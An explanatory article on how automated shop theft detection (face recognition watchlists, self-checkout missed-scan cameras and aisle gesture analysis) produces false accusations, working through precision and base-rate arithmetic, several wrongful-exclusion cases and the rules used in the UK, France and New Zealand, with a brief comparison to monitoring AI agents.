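# False accusations from automated shop theft detection, and their lessons for monitoring AI agents

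## How shops detect theft automatically

In August 2026, managers at a Sainsbury's supermarket in East Dulwich, south London, told an innocent customer, Matt Arnold, to leave. A member of staff said the cameras had flagged him. The shop was using face recognition software from Facewatch, a British company. The software compares the face of everyone who walks in with stored pictures of people whom retailers suspect of crimes. In Asian Trader's *Sainsbury's pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged*, a Facewatch spokesperson said that the software had sent a correct alert and that staff had mishandled it. Sainsbury's apologised to Arnold and also blamed human error.

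Facewatch is one example of software that analyses footage from shop cameras and alerts staff when a person or an act suggests theft. Shops use three kinds. Face recognition software alerts staff when someone who comes in seems to match a face on a watchlist, the stored faces of people the shop wants to be warned about. Self-checkout software uses cameras to compare the goods that pass over the till with those the customer has scanned, and calls an attendant if something appears to be missing from the bill. The third kind analyses how shoppers move in the aisles and sends staff a video clip when someone seems to slip a product into a pocket or bag.

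Till and aisle systems assess what a shopper has just done, and most of their errors occur when honest behaviour looks like theft. Face recognition checks only who somebody is. A match doesn't show what that person is doing on this visit, so any accusation depends entirely on an older record that shop staff may never have seen.

### From enrolment to record

Facewatch's privacy notice, *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy*, covers the process from a shop's first report to the deletion of the data. The process might start when a shop worker sees, or believes she sees, a man put a bottle of whisky in his coat on Monday.

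The shop first adds him to the watchlist by uploading his picture and a formal witness statement. Facewatch checks that the report shows an offence took place and gives reasonable grounds to suspect him of it. He does not need to have been convicted, and Facewatch does not describe any step where someone asks for his side before the entry goes live. The entry lasts up to 12 months from his last recorded incident, or two years if the incident involved a weapon or an assault. Facewatch says it leaves out anyone its age-estimation software puts under 18, or at 80 and over, unless their recorded actions make them a threat to somebody's safety.

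On Thursday he comes back, and a camera films him along with everybody else. Software finds each face in the video, and a cloud server converts it into a template, a set of numbers representing the face's measurements. The server already holds a template of his watchlist picture. Each algorithm makes templates differently, so an operator who changes the algorithm has to make new ones from the original photographs, according to *Terminology* (2022) by the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales.

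The software then compares Thursday's template with each one on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score, which is higher the closer the two sets of numbers are. The score is a position on the algorithm's own scale, so 99% does not mean a 99% chance that the two pictures show the same man. A stranger with similar features can score high, and the man himself can score low if he is looking down or the light is poor.

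Somebody therefore has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert. With a higher threshold, fewer innocent people set off alerts, but more people on the watchlist go unnoticed; a lower one has the opposite effect. Facewatch runs a second algorithm, from Amazon's cloud service, as a further check. It says in its notice that it sends an alert only if the similarity is at least 99% or one of its analysts considers the pictures a match. On that wording, a high-scoring alert could reach the shop before anyone had looked at it, although Facewatch says elsewhere in the notice that a trained employee checks every alert.

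The alert gives the shop the face images, the similarity percentage, the type of offence and any warning marker, for example for violence. Whoever receives it is supposed to compare the man with the pictures and decide whether they match. If they don't, a "no match" button removes the alert from view, and if nobody responds it disappears within an hour. This check also matters legally, because UK data protection law sets stricter conditions for decisions that a machine makes alone. Guidance from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), titled *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) and surveillance*, requires any human input to be active and to meaningfully influence the outcome. Facewatch relies on the human involvement when it tells the public that the right concerning automated decisions does not apply to its service.

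If staff accept the match, they follow the shop's procedure, which can mean doing nothing, watching the man, or telling him to leave.

Facewatch's system leaves a fairly thin record of each alert. The company keeps alerts for seven days so that its analysts can review their accuracy. It also keeps all the faces its cameras detect for up to seven days, whether or not they matched anything, so that a shop can enrol a suspect after the event. Sainsbury's said in Retail Systems' *Sainsbury's expands facial recognition rollout to 200 supermarkets* that images of unmatched shoppers are deleted immediately, but Facewatch promises this only for the templates, not the pictures. Facewatch's notice covers only data about faces and alerts, and has no provision for recording what staff said to the person they approached or whether it was the right person.

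### Where an innocent person gets caught

The watchlist entry can be wrong. If the shop worker misread what she saw on Monday, the man is listed as a thief, and the system will flag him even when every part of it works properly. The match score is high because the face really is his, and staff who compare the pictures see the same man and confirm the alert. Better matching software would only flag him more reliably. This happened to Danielle Horan, whom staff removed from shops after a mistaken Facewatch entry. Her case is one of several in *Private sector use of live facial recognition* (2026), a briefing from Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns against the technology.

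The number of shops a wrong watchlist entry can affect depends on who shares the list. In a letter closing an investigation of Facewatch, the ICO described a shared national watchlist as a key element of the service, with one business uploading a suspect and others receiving the alerts. Facewatch says that it limits alerts to an area relevant to the shop and the crime. Auror, a company whose software retailers use to log and report crime, launched a rival live facial recognition system in British shops in July 2026. According to *Auror launches facial recognition tool in UK stores* (Tarre, 2026), each retailer builds a watchlist from its own records, and Auror does not merge them. Separate lists confine a mistake to one company's shops, of which there may be a great many, but do not make the mistake less likely.

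The software can also mistake a stranger for someone on the list, even when the list entry is correct. Staff who check the match carefully may well catch this error, because the two faces differ, but they don't always. According to Big Brother Watch, Facewatch admitted that its software and its "super-recogniser", an employee unusually good at recognising faces, had both mistaken a teenage girl in a Home Bargains store for somebody else.

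Big Brother Watch lists only these two causes of false accusations. According to the companies, Arnold's case had a third cause. The watchlist entry and the match were both correct, but staff approached the wrong man. Improving the algorithm would not prevent this mistake, because it happens after the alert. The camera flags someone at the door, and by the time a manager acts, that person may be three aisles away and someone of similar build may be standing at the till.

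### The words for alerts and errors

Much of the argument over these systems arises because people use the same percentage for different things. An example with invented figures helps define the terms. Suppose 1,000 shoppers pass a camera, 10 of them are on the watchlist, and every entry on the list is correct.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the watchlist | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Not on the watchlist | 3 | 987 | 990 |
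| Total | 12 | 988 | 1,000 |

The three alerts about people who are not on the list are false alerts, and the one person on the list who walked in without triggering an alert is a missed case. The base rate is the share of monitored people who are real cases, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The detection rate is the share of real cases that trigger an alert, which is 9 of 10, or 90%. The false-alert rate is the share of innocent people who trigger an alert, which is 3 of 990, or about 0.3%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, which is 9 of 12, or 75%.

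A system with a false-alert rate of 0.3% can still be wrong in a quarter of its alerts. By Bayes' rule, the formula that links the two numbers, the share of wrong alerts rises as theft becomes rarer, even if the false-alert rate stays the same. For staff responding to an alert, the more useful number is precision, the share of alerts that are correct.

Sainsbury's and Facewatch don't use either measure, but give an "accuracy rate" of 99.98%. Sainsbury's did not specify in its statement to Asian Trader what this is a percentage of. If accuracy means the share of all shoppers the software classifies correctly, the system in the table scores 99.6%, and a camera that never raised an alert would score 99%.

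Police definitions differ from the ones here in two ways. First, the College of Policing divides false alerts by everybody who passes the camera, not only the innocent, which hardly changes the result when nearly everybody is innocent. Second, and more importantly, the police call an alert true if the two pictures show the same person, whether or not that person should be on the list. Suppose a shop worker had put one of the nine people in the table on the list by mistake. The police would still count nine true alerts and three false ones, a precision of 75%. Here, any alert about an innocent person is false, so precision would drop to 67%. Arnold's case would not count as a false alert under either definition, because the alert was correct. He suffered a wrongful accusation, which is action against an innocent person because of an alert or a wrong entry.

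Missed cases are harder to count than false alerts because a miss produces no alert. Police forces estimate the miss rate by putting officers and staff on a test watchlist, sending them through the crowd and counting how many the system detects.

AI agents are AI models that carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser. People who monitor them follow the same steps as shops do. They decide what counts as misbehaviour, have a monitor (often another AI model) score each session's log, set a threshold, check the alerts and act on them. Like shops, they are looking for something rare among mostly innocent activity, and they can also start from a bad definition, get a false alert or blame the wrong agent.

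### How widely shops use these systems

Over 125 retailers with thousands of stores between them use Facewatch, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch retail facial recognition to notify police of repeat offender matches*. They include Home Bargains, B&M and Frasers Group. Sainsbury's began a trial in two stores in September 2025. By the end of June 2026 it had the system in more than 55 stores and planned to add it to up to 150 more before Christmas, according to Vimal (2026) in *Sainsbury's sales rise 3.1% as grocery momentum offsets clothing decline*.

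Facewatch's alerts more than doubled, from 252,943 in 2024 to 516,739 in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch FRT records twice as many UK retail alerts in 2025*. It sent another 297,433 in the first half of 2026, including a monthly record of 57,111 in June, according to the company's announcement in Asian Trader's *Facewatch alerts retailers to nearly 300,000 repeat offender visits*. Facewatch presents each alert as a known repeat offender entering a shop, which assumes that every watchlist entry and every match was correct. These totals cannot be used to check that assumption. Calculating a false-alert rate would require the number of innocent shoppers who passed the cameras and the number of false alerts.

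In July 2026 Facewatch announced a feature, due in the autumn, that would alert the police within seconds when one of "the most serious offenders" sets off a match (Stan, 2026, *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged*).

Some large retailers have avoided live face recognition. A director of the Co-op Group told a parliamentary committee in September 2024 that the company had no plans to use it, because it could not see what useful intervention an alert would lead to. On 30 November 2026 Big Brother Watch, summarising a *Daily Mail* report (2026), wrote that Tesco would adopt Auror's platform and "non-live" face recognition across 3,000 stores. Non-live, or retrospective, face recognition does not trigger alerts as people enter a shop. In Tesco's earlier trial, as Auror described it, trained staff at a security centre in Daventry reviewed footage of thefts and serious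 incidents afterwards, and could run face recognition on still images if an investigation required it. A wrong match can still happen, but it goes to an investigator who has time to check it rather than to a manager who is facing the customer.

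## Deciding what counts as suspicious

Before software can raise an alert about theft, somebody has to decide what it should look for. Systems that monitor tills and aisles look for acts the operator has chosen, such as bagging a tin that the till has not scanned, while face recognition looks for people chosen for a watchlist.

The operator cannot use theft itself as the criterion, because theft depends on intent. A shopper who walks out with a tin she hasn't paid for may have meant to take it or forgotten it was there, and the footage can be identical in both cases. The operator instead picks something that a camera can record, or that a member of staff is willing to write down, and some honest people will always fit that description.

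### Unscanned items at the till

Walmart began using cameras to catch unscanned goods in about 2017. Two years later the programme, called Missed Scan Detection, was running at staffed tills and self-checkouts in more than 1,000 stores, according to Engadget (2019). One of the suppliers was Everseen, an Irish company that now says it handles over 15 million transactions a day in more than 10,000 stores (*Retail Shrink Statistics*).

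A camera films the customer moving goods past the scanner and into a bag, and the software compares the footage with the till's log of scanned barcodes. If an item goes past without a matching scan in the log, the software treats it as missed. At Walmart, according to employees in Best Life's *Walmart Employees Slam "Really Uncomfortable" Self-Checkout Experience*, the till then pauses, a light comes on above it and nearby staff get a text message. Staff are told to go over and try to sort the problem out, and they may not accuse the customer of theft.

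This comparison can miss theft and can also flag honest customers. In 2020, anonymous Walmart employees calling themselves the Concerned Home Office Associates sent *Wired* a video of their own tests. The software raised no alert when a customer scanned two of the same item at once, according to Fox Business' *Walmart says employee complaints about AI technology are a non-issue*, presumably because one movement matched one scan. The testers got about $100 of goods past it. In another test, somebody put a phone on the scanner and the system called for staff, the technology site KnowTechie reported. A customer's own phone produces no scan, so the software treated it as an unpaid item.

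The group minded the false alerts more than the missed thefts. Each false alert sent a worker to stand close to a customer during the coronavirus pandemic. HuffPost obtained emails in which corporate staff discussed how the software flagged legitimate scans as missed ones, and wondered whether to switch it off to preserve social distancing. Walmart replied that its existing technology "is the best option for the customer".

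A few staged tests cannot show how often these errors happen. Seven other current and former Walmart employees told the news site Insider that the software was very effective at flagging missed scans, according to Best Life. They complained instead that customers grew defensive afterward. Both groups of employees may be right, since software that catches nearly every missed scan can also stop many customers who scanned everything.

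Better cameras and software should reduce the errors in the video, but they would not help a customer who wrongly thought a tin had scanned.

### How many missed scans are theft

Retailers do not know how much of their loss is theft. The largest study of the question so far, published in 2026, included 39 retailers. Matt Hopkins, a criminologist, led it for ECR Retail Loss, a research group that works with retailers. Customers missed a scan in between 1% and 4.8% of transactions, according to the University of Leicester, where Hopkins works. The retailers' estimates of the share of their loss that was theft ranged from 6% to 80%.

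Some of the spread may reflect real differences between shops. But the retailers told the researchers that they struggle to tell malicious missed scans from accidental ones, which suggests that much of the spread comes from guesswork.

Suppose customers in a shop miss a scan in 48 of 1,000 transactions, and the software catches all 48 and flags nothing else. If 6% of the missed scans are theft, staff will approach about 3 thieves and 45 honest customers. If 80% are theft, they will approach about 38 thieves and 10 honest customers, even though the software detects missed scans equally well in both cases. The retailers' percentages refer to the value lost, so applying them to incidents is only an illustration.

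Whether those 45 alerts are false depends on what the shop set out to find. The software's precision is 100% if the shop wants to detect missed scans, but 6% if it wants to detect thieves. A supplier can truthfully advertise 100% precision to a shop whose guards act as if every alert identified a thief. Everseen avoids this problem by claiming to detect more than 30 "loss and error patterns", without calling them thefts.

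Several people in the industry think most missed scans are innocent. Everseen described most of the checkout problems it picks up as accidental, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Engadget attributed most of Walmart's incidents to causes such as forgetful shoppers and tired cashiers. "Most self-checkout loss is generated by ordinary people making everyday mistakes," Colin Peacock of ECR Retail Loss told The Grocer. His statement seems overconfident, since some retailers in the study he was discussing blamed theft for 80% of the loss.

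Better evidence comes from cashiers, who have training and practice and, unless they are helping a friend, nothing to gain from leaving an item unscanned. *The Impact and Control of Losses at the Self Checkout*, an older ECR Retail Loss study, reports that one retailer found its cashiers were three times as likely as self-scanning customers to miss an item. This is only one retailer, but if its cashiers missed items more often than customers did, a customer's missed scan is poor evidence of dishonesty.

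Adrian Beck, another criminologist, studied "scan and go", in which customers scan goods with a handset or phone as they shop. According to ECR Retail Loss' *Self-Checkout in Retail*, staff found an error in 43.4% of cases on average when they rescanned the whole basket, and in 2.88% when they rescanned only part of it. Shops may have picked doubtful baskets for the full check, which would inflate the higher number. Even so, it seems unlikely that two in five of these shoppers were stealing. A survey by The Grocer found that almost 40% of UK shoppers had failed to scan at least one item at a self-checkout, and 38% had put a loose item through as something else.

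Even a walkaway, the trade's term for leaving without paying for anything, can be an accident. According to a survey of 18 retailers by ECR Retail Loss, some contactless payments do not go through the first time, and a customer who has tapped a card and picked up her bags may not notice. Walkaways are much rarer than missed scans, but in the 2026 study they cost €88 each on average, compared with €2.50 for a missed scan. If a shop treats every alert as a possible theft, most of the quarrels it risks with customers will be over missed scans worth about €2.50.

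Shops can often avoid judging intent at the till. Many systems first show a message asking the customer to check or rescan an item, and in more than 80% of cases the customer then puts it right. This doesn't prove that 80% were honest, because a thief who sees the message will often scan the item too. But the shop gets its money either way, without accusing anyone. In the same study, screens that show customers footage of themselves scanning reduced losses by 12%, slightly more than the 9% for technology that identifies missed scans. Hopkins told The Grocer that the biggest gains come from making it easier for customers to scan accurately, "not from trying to read their intent".

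### Gestures in the aisle

Software that monitors the aisles has no till record to compare with the video, so it has to rely on movement alone. For example, when a shopper takes a product from a shelf and reaches into a bag, the software labels the movement as concealment and sends staff a short clip.

*French supermarkets are turning to AI to catch shoplifters* (Farrant, 2026) reports that thousands of French supermarkets now use such software. It can flag concealment, as well as a shopper who keeps touching products without scanning them. Veesion, the main French supplier, has its software in 2,000 to 3,000 of the country's shops. In a submission to the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, Veesion (2022) called its product a decision aid that processes only gestures and posture. It promised that the software would not recognise faces, record identities or follow a particular customer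 through the shop, even one who had stolen something.

These limits protect shoppers in one respect, because a false alert on one visit does not by itself carry over to the next. But they also prevent the software from knowing whether the shopper paid, which is the most important fact. Someone who has forgotten to pick up a basket and puts a yoghurt in her own bag makes the same movement as someone stealing it, and the two differ only when they reach the till. By then a guard already has the clip, and software that cannot follow a customer cannot correct the alert, so only the staff can wait to see whether she pays.

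People disagree somewhat about how clear these movements are. ACN, a French trade body for digital security companies, told the regulator that the technology uses "objective gestures of theft" to show guards where to look ("gestes objectifs de vol" in ACN (2023)). Nelson Lopes, who manages a supermarket in Montreuil, near Paris, and receives the alerts, told Farrant that an alert "might be a simple gesture, it might be an ambiguous gesture". In his experience, concealment is the most useful signal. That is plausible, since most people put their shopping in a basket or trolley, but his remark is about thieves and is little guide to how many honest customers also conceal items.

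Shopkeepers who pay for the software tend to like it. One told Farrant that he lost nearly €60,000 in his first year, before he had the software, and that losses had since fallen by about half. A Paris pharmacist pays €200 a month and estimates that she saves €4,000 a year plus the cost of a guard. Neither figure is compared with results from a shop without the software, or takes into account the customers whom staff watched or stopped for nothing.

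The CNIL holds that French shops may not use these cameras unless parliament passes a law to authorise them. In 2022 it argued that adding analysis software to a camera changes the nature of the device. Veesion disagreed and asked the regulator to write that only the "uses" had changed. It argued that shops already film customers to prevent theft, and the software just makes them better at preventing it. This argument is weak because the software works on a larger scale than a guard does. A guard looks at a few screens and forgets most of what he sees, whereas the software applies one definition of suspicious movement to every customer in view, all day.

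A more technical dispute is over people's right under European data protection law to object to some uses of their data. A system for catching thieves would be useless if thieves could opt out. Nacera Bekhat, a CNIL official, told Baqué (2025, *Nacera Bekhat, CNIL*) that a law would therefore have to remove that right and add strong safeguards in exchange. Veesion had offered to let customers switch off a camera with a QR code or a button at the entrance. It also argued that the right is not absolute and that a shop may refuse an objection if it has compelling reasons, such as protecting its goods.

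Suspicion can also be defined by a fixed list of visible events, as France did for the 2024 Olympics. Parliament allowed software to analyse public camera footage in real time, but a decree limited it to flagging eight events, including an abandoned object, a person on the ground after a fall, someone in a prohibited area, a weapon and the start of a fire. The list appears in *Sur la proposition de loi visant à améliorer la protection des commerçants* (Midy, 2026), a report by the member of parliament who wants to legalise the software in shops. A person who receives one of these alerts can check it against the footage without guessing anyone's intentions. France's Constitutional Council upheld the law partly because the list was fixed and partly because the law did not cover risks to property.

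Shop software would flag something vaguer, which Midy himself describes as a "suspicious movement". The software alerts the shopkeeper, who has to analyse the clip and decide what to do. A parliamentary committee turned his bill into a temporary experiment solely to prevent theft. The National Assembly passed it with an end date of 31 December 2027 and sent it to the Sénat, the upper house. Midy then tried to attach the same measure to a wider security law in 2026, but a joint committee of the two houses dropped it, according to *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that opposes the technology. The group wrote in September 2026 that both the CNIL and the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, had found such software illegal, and that shops were still installing it on a large scale.

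### What puts a person on a watchlist

When a customer bags an unscanned item, the alert concerns that item on that day. But if a staff member decides she was stealing and adds her to a facial recognition watchlist, her face can trigger alerts for the next year. The watchlist entry records that staff member's judgement about her intent, which staff who receive the later alerts can rarely check.

Facewatch asks for reasonable grounds to suspect an offence, but the shop need not have called the police. Big Brother Watch (2023) objected that there was "no criminal threshold" for an entry. According to SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), a critical blog article, the decision in practice is usually based on an employee's memory and a still from the shop's cameras.

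Police in England and Wales can arrest people on reasonable suspicion, so it is not an absurdly low standard. But an arrest starts a process in which other people test the suspicion, and the suspect hears the allegation and can answer it. A Facewatch entry starts no such process, and the person usually finds out about it when a guard approaches them in the shop.

The grounds for suspicion can also be broad. SmarterArticles summarised a 2022 complaint to the ICO about Facewatch, which the law firm AWO drafted for the director of Big Brother Watch. Facewatch's categories at the time included verbal abuse, "urban explorer" and "other", none of which necessarily describes a crime. Its user guide allowed shops to report incidents up to two years old, for which the footage may be gone and the employee's memory poor. The ICO later found that Facewatch had breached data protection law in several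 ways, and the company changed some of its practices.

According to the same complaint, Facewatch used algorithms to estimate where a suspect was likely to offend next, then shared the entry with subscribing shops within eight miles in London and up to 46 miles in very rural areas. An eight-mile radius covers about 200 square miles, a third of Greater London. Most of the subscribing shops in that area had never dealt with the person and received only a photograph and a short description of the incident.

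### The case of Byron Long

On 29 April 2025 Byron Long, 66, went into a B&M discount store at Cardiff Bay Retail Park. Staff said he was barred for stealing £75 of goods three weeks earlier. On the earlier visit he had taken only a £7 packet of cat treats, and he had paid for it. The shop's CCTV footage confirmed this, according to SmarterArticles.

The face recognition system correctly matched the man in the doorway to his watchlist picture. Only the claim that he had stolen something was false, and nobody who received the alert had a reason to recheck it.

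B&M apologised and offered him a £25 voucher, which he refused. Facewatch attributed the incident to human error and said the technology had not failed. That is true of the matching software, but Facewatch also designed the procedure that accepted the entry, and footage that would have disproved the accusation existed throughout.

In February 2026, staff at a Home Bargains told Ian Clayton, a retired health and safety professional from Chester, to put his shopping down and leave because the system had identified him as a shoplifter. He obtained the data Facewatch held on him and learned that somebody had wrongly connected him with a shoplifting incident. An entry can therefore be false even when a theft did take place, if the person reporting it picks out the wrong customer from the footage.

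### Stricter rules in New Zealand

Foodstuffs North Island, which franchises more than 300 supermarkets in New Zealand, uses face recognition in some of them under different rules. Its *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026), published in August, contains the current version. The company says the sole purpose is to prevent further harmful behaviour by people who have offended before.

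| | Facewatch | Foodstuffs North Island |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for an entry | An offence that the shop has reasonable grounds to suspect | Violence, threats or abuse; damage; stealing or trying to steal high-value items; returning despite a trespass notice for harmful behaviour; actively helping an offender |
| Who approves it | A shop employee reports it and Facewatch reviews the report | Two authorised employees of the shop |
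| People under 18 | Left out unless their actions make them a threat to safety | Never enrolled |
| Which shops get alerts | Subscribers in an area Facewatch considers relevant | Only the shop that made the entry |
| How long it lasts | 12 months from the last incident, or two years if it involved a weapon or an assault | Up to two years, or three months for an accomplice |

Foodstuffs also forbids its shops to enrol vulnerable people, which it defines as people with a disability. A reviewer checks the entries every three months and can remove those with poor pictures, too many false alerts or mistakes in the procedure.

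The two sets of rules require similar proof. Foodstuffs requires its staff to "reasonably believe, based on supporting evidence" that the person did one of the listed things, which is similar to Facewatch's reasonable grounds. Neither procedure includes hearing the person's side before enrolment. A Foodstuffs entry for theft can last twice as long as a Facewatch one. Some of Foodstuffs' listed grounds are also open to interpretation. They don't set a price above which an item counts as high-value, and employees may disagree about when a rude customer becomes abusive.

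The real differences are that fewer kinds of incident qualify, a second employee has to approve the entry, and a mistake stays in one shop. The second approval might have helped Byron Long. Both employees have to take reasonable steps to confirm that the person meets the criteria and that the information is accurate, and anyone who watched the footage of his visit would have seen him pay. But the rule works only if the second employee checks the footage herself instead of relying on her colleague's account.

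With separate lists, the false entry would still have been made, but fewer places could have turned Long away, and the shop that received the alert would at least have been the one that held the footage.

### Broad, shared lists or narrow ones

Retailers want watchlists because repeat offenders cause much of the harm. Between 2023 and 2025, they committed 47.1% of the retail crime incidents that Foodstuffs' North Island supermarkets recorded, and 58% in the stores with face recognition. The second figure may be higher partly because those stores are better at recognising returning offenders. Before they had the software, they relied on guards to remember faces, which failed whenever the guard who had dealt with someone was off shift or had left.

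Shops also have reason to share their lists of barred people. A man barred from one supermarket can walk to the next, which will have no warning about him unless the first shares its list. A small shop with only a few recorded incidents would gain the most from other shops' reports. Shops also cannot always leave thefts to the police. Foodstuffs North Island says police in New Zealand have told its stores that officers do not attend thefts of goods worth less than NZ$1,000.

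There is also a case for enrolling people on broad grounds. Foodstuffs says theft is often an early sign of other harmful behaviour, and its stores report growing violence and assaults associated with theft. If that is right, a shop that enrols people only after an assault acts too late. But most people who take something small never hit anybody, and a list that includes all of them to find the violent few will contain many weak and disputed entries.

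False entries are the first reason to keep lists narrow. A false entry in one shop's list keeps an innocent person out of that shop, but if the list is shared, every subscribing shop within eight miles can turn him away. Staff at the other shops have no footage of the original visit and no colleague who remembers it. Longer lists also produce more false matches, because there are more faces an innocent customer might resemble.

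Foodstuffs' results suggest that a list can work without being shared. An independent evaluator estimated that, from the start of the trial to the beginning of July 2026, face recognition reduced shoplifting by 23% and serious harmful behaviour by 13% in the stores that used it. Those stores kept separate lists throughout the period covered by Foodstuffs North Island's description of its present rules, and the company has decided to continue with them. The estimates don't measure how much more a shared list would have prevented, but given these results, anyone who claims that sharing is indispensable needs to provide evidence for it.

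Auror's system keeps a separate list for each retailer, which is a compromise, though in a chain with hundreds of branches an entry may still reach many shops. Another compromise would be to share entries according to the type of incident. Other shops most need a warning when someone has attacked staff, and such attacks usually leave witnesses and footage. They have much less need of a warning about a disputed theft of £75. A retailer could share entries about attacks once a second person has watched the recording, and keep entries about disputed thefts in the shop that made them.

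## Calculating how many alerts will be wrong

Face recognition alerts can point to the wrong person even if every entry on a shop's watchlist is correct. Before it buys a camera, the shop can use simple arithmetic to estimate how many alerts will be wrong in this way.

### Precision when thieves are rare

Suppose a supermarket gets 1,000,000 visits in a year, and people on its watchlist make 100 of them. The software detects listed people on 90% of their visits and wrongly flags 0.02% of all other visits, or 1 in 5,000.

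The 100 visits by listed people produce 90 correct alerts, and the other 999,900 visits produce about 200 false ones. Staff therefore get about 290 alerts with a precision of 31%, so a guard who acts on every alert will be wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

To do the same for any shop, multiply the base rate by the detection rate, which gives the share of visits that produce a correct alert. Then multiply the innocent share of visits by the false-alert rate, which gives the share that produce a false alert. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alert rate, Bayes' rule is:

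precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

For the supermarket, that is 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.00019998), or about 0.31. The formula works for any detector of rare events, including monitors for AI agents.

The base rate, which here means how often listed people visit, matters as much as the software. The software is the same throughout the table, and only the base rate changes.

| Visits by listed people, per million | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
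|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| 100 | 90 | 200 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 200 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 198 | 98% |

A supplier that measured its precision in a shop with many repeat thieves cannot promise the same precision to a quiet one.

When listed visitors are rare, detecting more of them barely raises precision. If the supermarket's software detected all 100, precision would rise only from 31% to 33%. Halving the false-alert rate would raise precision to 47%, and cutting that rate to a tenth would raise precision to 82%.

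Most alerts can therefore be wrong even when the false-alert rate sounds strict. British police guidance suggests a rate below 1 in 1,000 in most situations, according to the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a test of software that some British police use. At exactly 1 in 1,000, the supermarket would get about 1,000 false alerts and 90 correct ones, a precision of 8%.

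Police in Wales had a similar result when they used face recognition at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff. Fortune (2018) reported that 173 of the system's 2,470 possible matches, or 7%, were correct.

London's Metropolitan Police have done much better. The force said that one in 33,000 people who came within range of its cameras set off a false alert, according to Techdirt's *Facial Recognition Still Struggles To Recognize Faces*. The BBC, quoted on Slashdot, reported in 2024 that one alert in 40 was false. The two figures are compatible. If they cover similar periods, every 33,000 people who passed the cameras produced about 40 alerts, 39 of them correct. In the supermarket example, 33,000 visits would include only about three by listed people.

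### What 99.98% accuracy could mean

Facewatch advertises an accuracy of 99.98%, which leaves an error rate of 0.02%, but this could be a share of visits or of alerts. If the software wrongly flags 0.02% of visits, most alerts at a shop like the supermarket above will be wrong. If 0.02% of alerts are wrong, about 103 of the 516,739 alerts Facewatch sent in 2025 would have been wrong, or two a week across all its shops.

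If accuracy means the share of all visits classified correctly, the supermarket's software would also be 99.98% accurate, and switching it off would raise that figure to 99.99%.

Matt Arnold, whom Sainsbury's wrongly told to leave, took the figure as a share of shoppers. Asian Trader reported that he told BBC London the remaining errors would affect a lot of people because millions visit Sainsbury's each week. He put the error rate at 0.2%, which is ten times too high.

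The company has publicly explained how it reaches the figure more clearly than what the figure measures. According to Biometric Update, it comes from two algorithms and human review. SmarterArticles calls it an operational claim about matches that the company judges itself, without an independent audit. If that is right, the figure is probably a share of alerts, and most shoppers face little risk from a wrong match.

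But Facewatch can only count the errors that somebody notices, and the rest count as successes. Its analysts judge a match from pictures, and two people who looked alike to the software may look alike to an analyst too. Shop staff might find out whether the match is right by speaking to the customer, but an alert disappears within an hour if they don't respond.

A share of correct matches also leaves out false watchlist entries, so the alert about Byron Long would count as accurate.

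Facewatch (2023) earlier claimed 99.87% accuracy in "live conditions". If both figures are the share of alerts that were correct, errors have fallen from 1 in 770 alerts to 1 in 5,000. Half a million alerts a year is plenty of data to detect such an improvement, if somebody reliably identifies the wrong alerts.

Outsiders have audited other parts of Facewatch's work. In June 2026 the company gained certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The auditor found no breaches of the standard and called the company's governance "mature", according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch gains responsible AI certification for retail facial recognition platform*. This is evidence that Facewatch has procedures for managing risk, but the article does not mention any test of the error rate.

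Developers also publish accuracy figures, but these can come from conditions very different from a shop's. SAFR, a developer that Facewatch mentioned in its 2023 statement, gives a precision of 99.897% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of photographs. Precision in such a test depends on how many true matches the testers included, so the figure does not apply to a shop where almost nobody is on the watchlist.

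In a report on fingerprint software, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls any single performance number "inadequate to fully represent accuracy", because false alerts and misses trade off against each other. To check Facewatch's claim, a shop would need to know how many people passed the cameras, how many alerts there were, how many were wrong, and who judged whether each alert was right.

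### What the New Zealand trial counted

Foodstuffs North Island's trial provides some of those numbers. It ran in 25 supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024, while New Zealand's privacy regulator monitored it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) reports that the cameras made 225,972,004 face scans and the software raised 1,742 alerts, of which 1,208 were confirmed matches. Each supermarket averaged about 70 alerts, or one every three days.

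About 69% of the alerts were confirmed. The other 534 amount to one unconfirmed alert per 423,000 scans, which sounds like a very low error rate.

The total includes repeated scans of the same person. It averages about 42,000 scans per shop per day, far more than the number of people a supermarket normally serves. If each visit produced 10 scans on average, there was one unconfirmed alert for every 42,000 visits, or one for every 21,000 if each visit produced 20. A supplier could halve its error rate per scan by having the cameras scan everybody twice as often, even if the system flagged exactly the same people.

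Some of the 534 unconfirmed alerts may have been correct. *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a critical guest post by Sagen for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, quotes the regulator's full report on the shops' notes. For 70 alerts, the notes did not make clear whether the person was a match or whether staff had approached them. In another 31 cases, staff had approached the person but recorded no match, and three more cases were unclear. If all 104 alerts were correct and none is already in the confirmed total, precision was 75%. It could be higher, because some people may have left before staff could compare the pictures.

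Confirmed alerts are not proof of guilt either, because staff confirmed only that the faces matched, not that the watchlist entry was true.

Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024) says that "we've gotten it right over 98% of the time". That cannot be the share of alerts that staff confirmed. The company seems to have counted an error only when staff approached somebody and then found they had the wrong person, so a false alert that staff rejected on the screen would count as a success. This is a fair way to judge the whole procedure, including the human checks, but it overstates how often the software was right.

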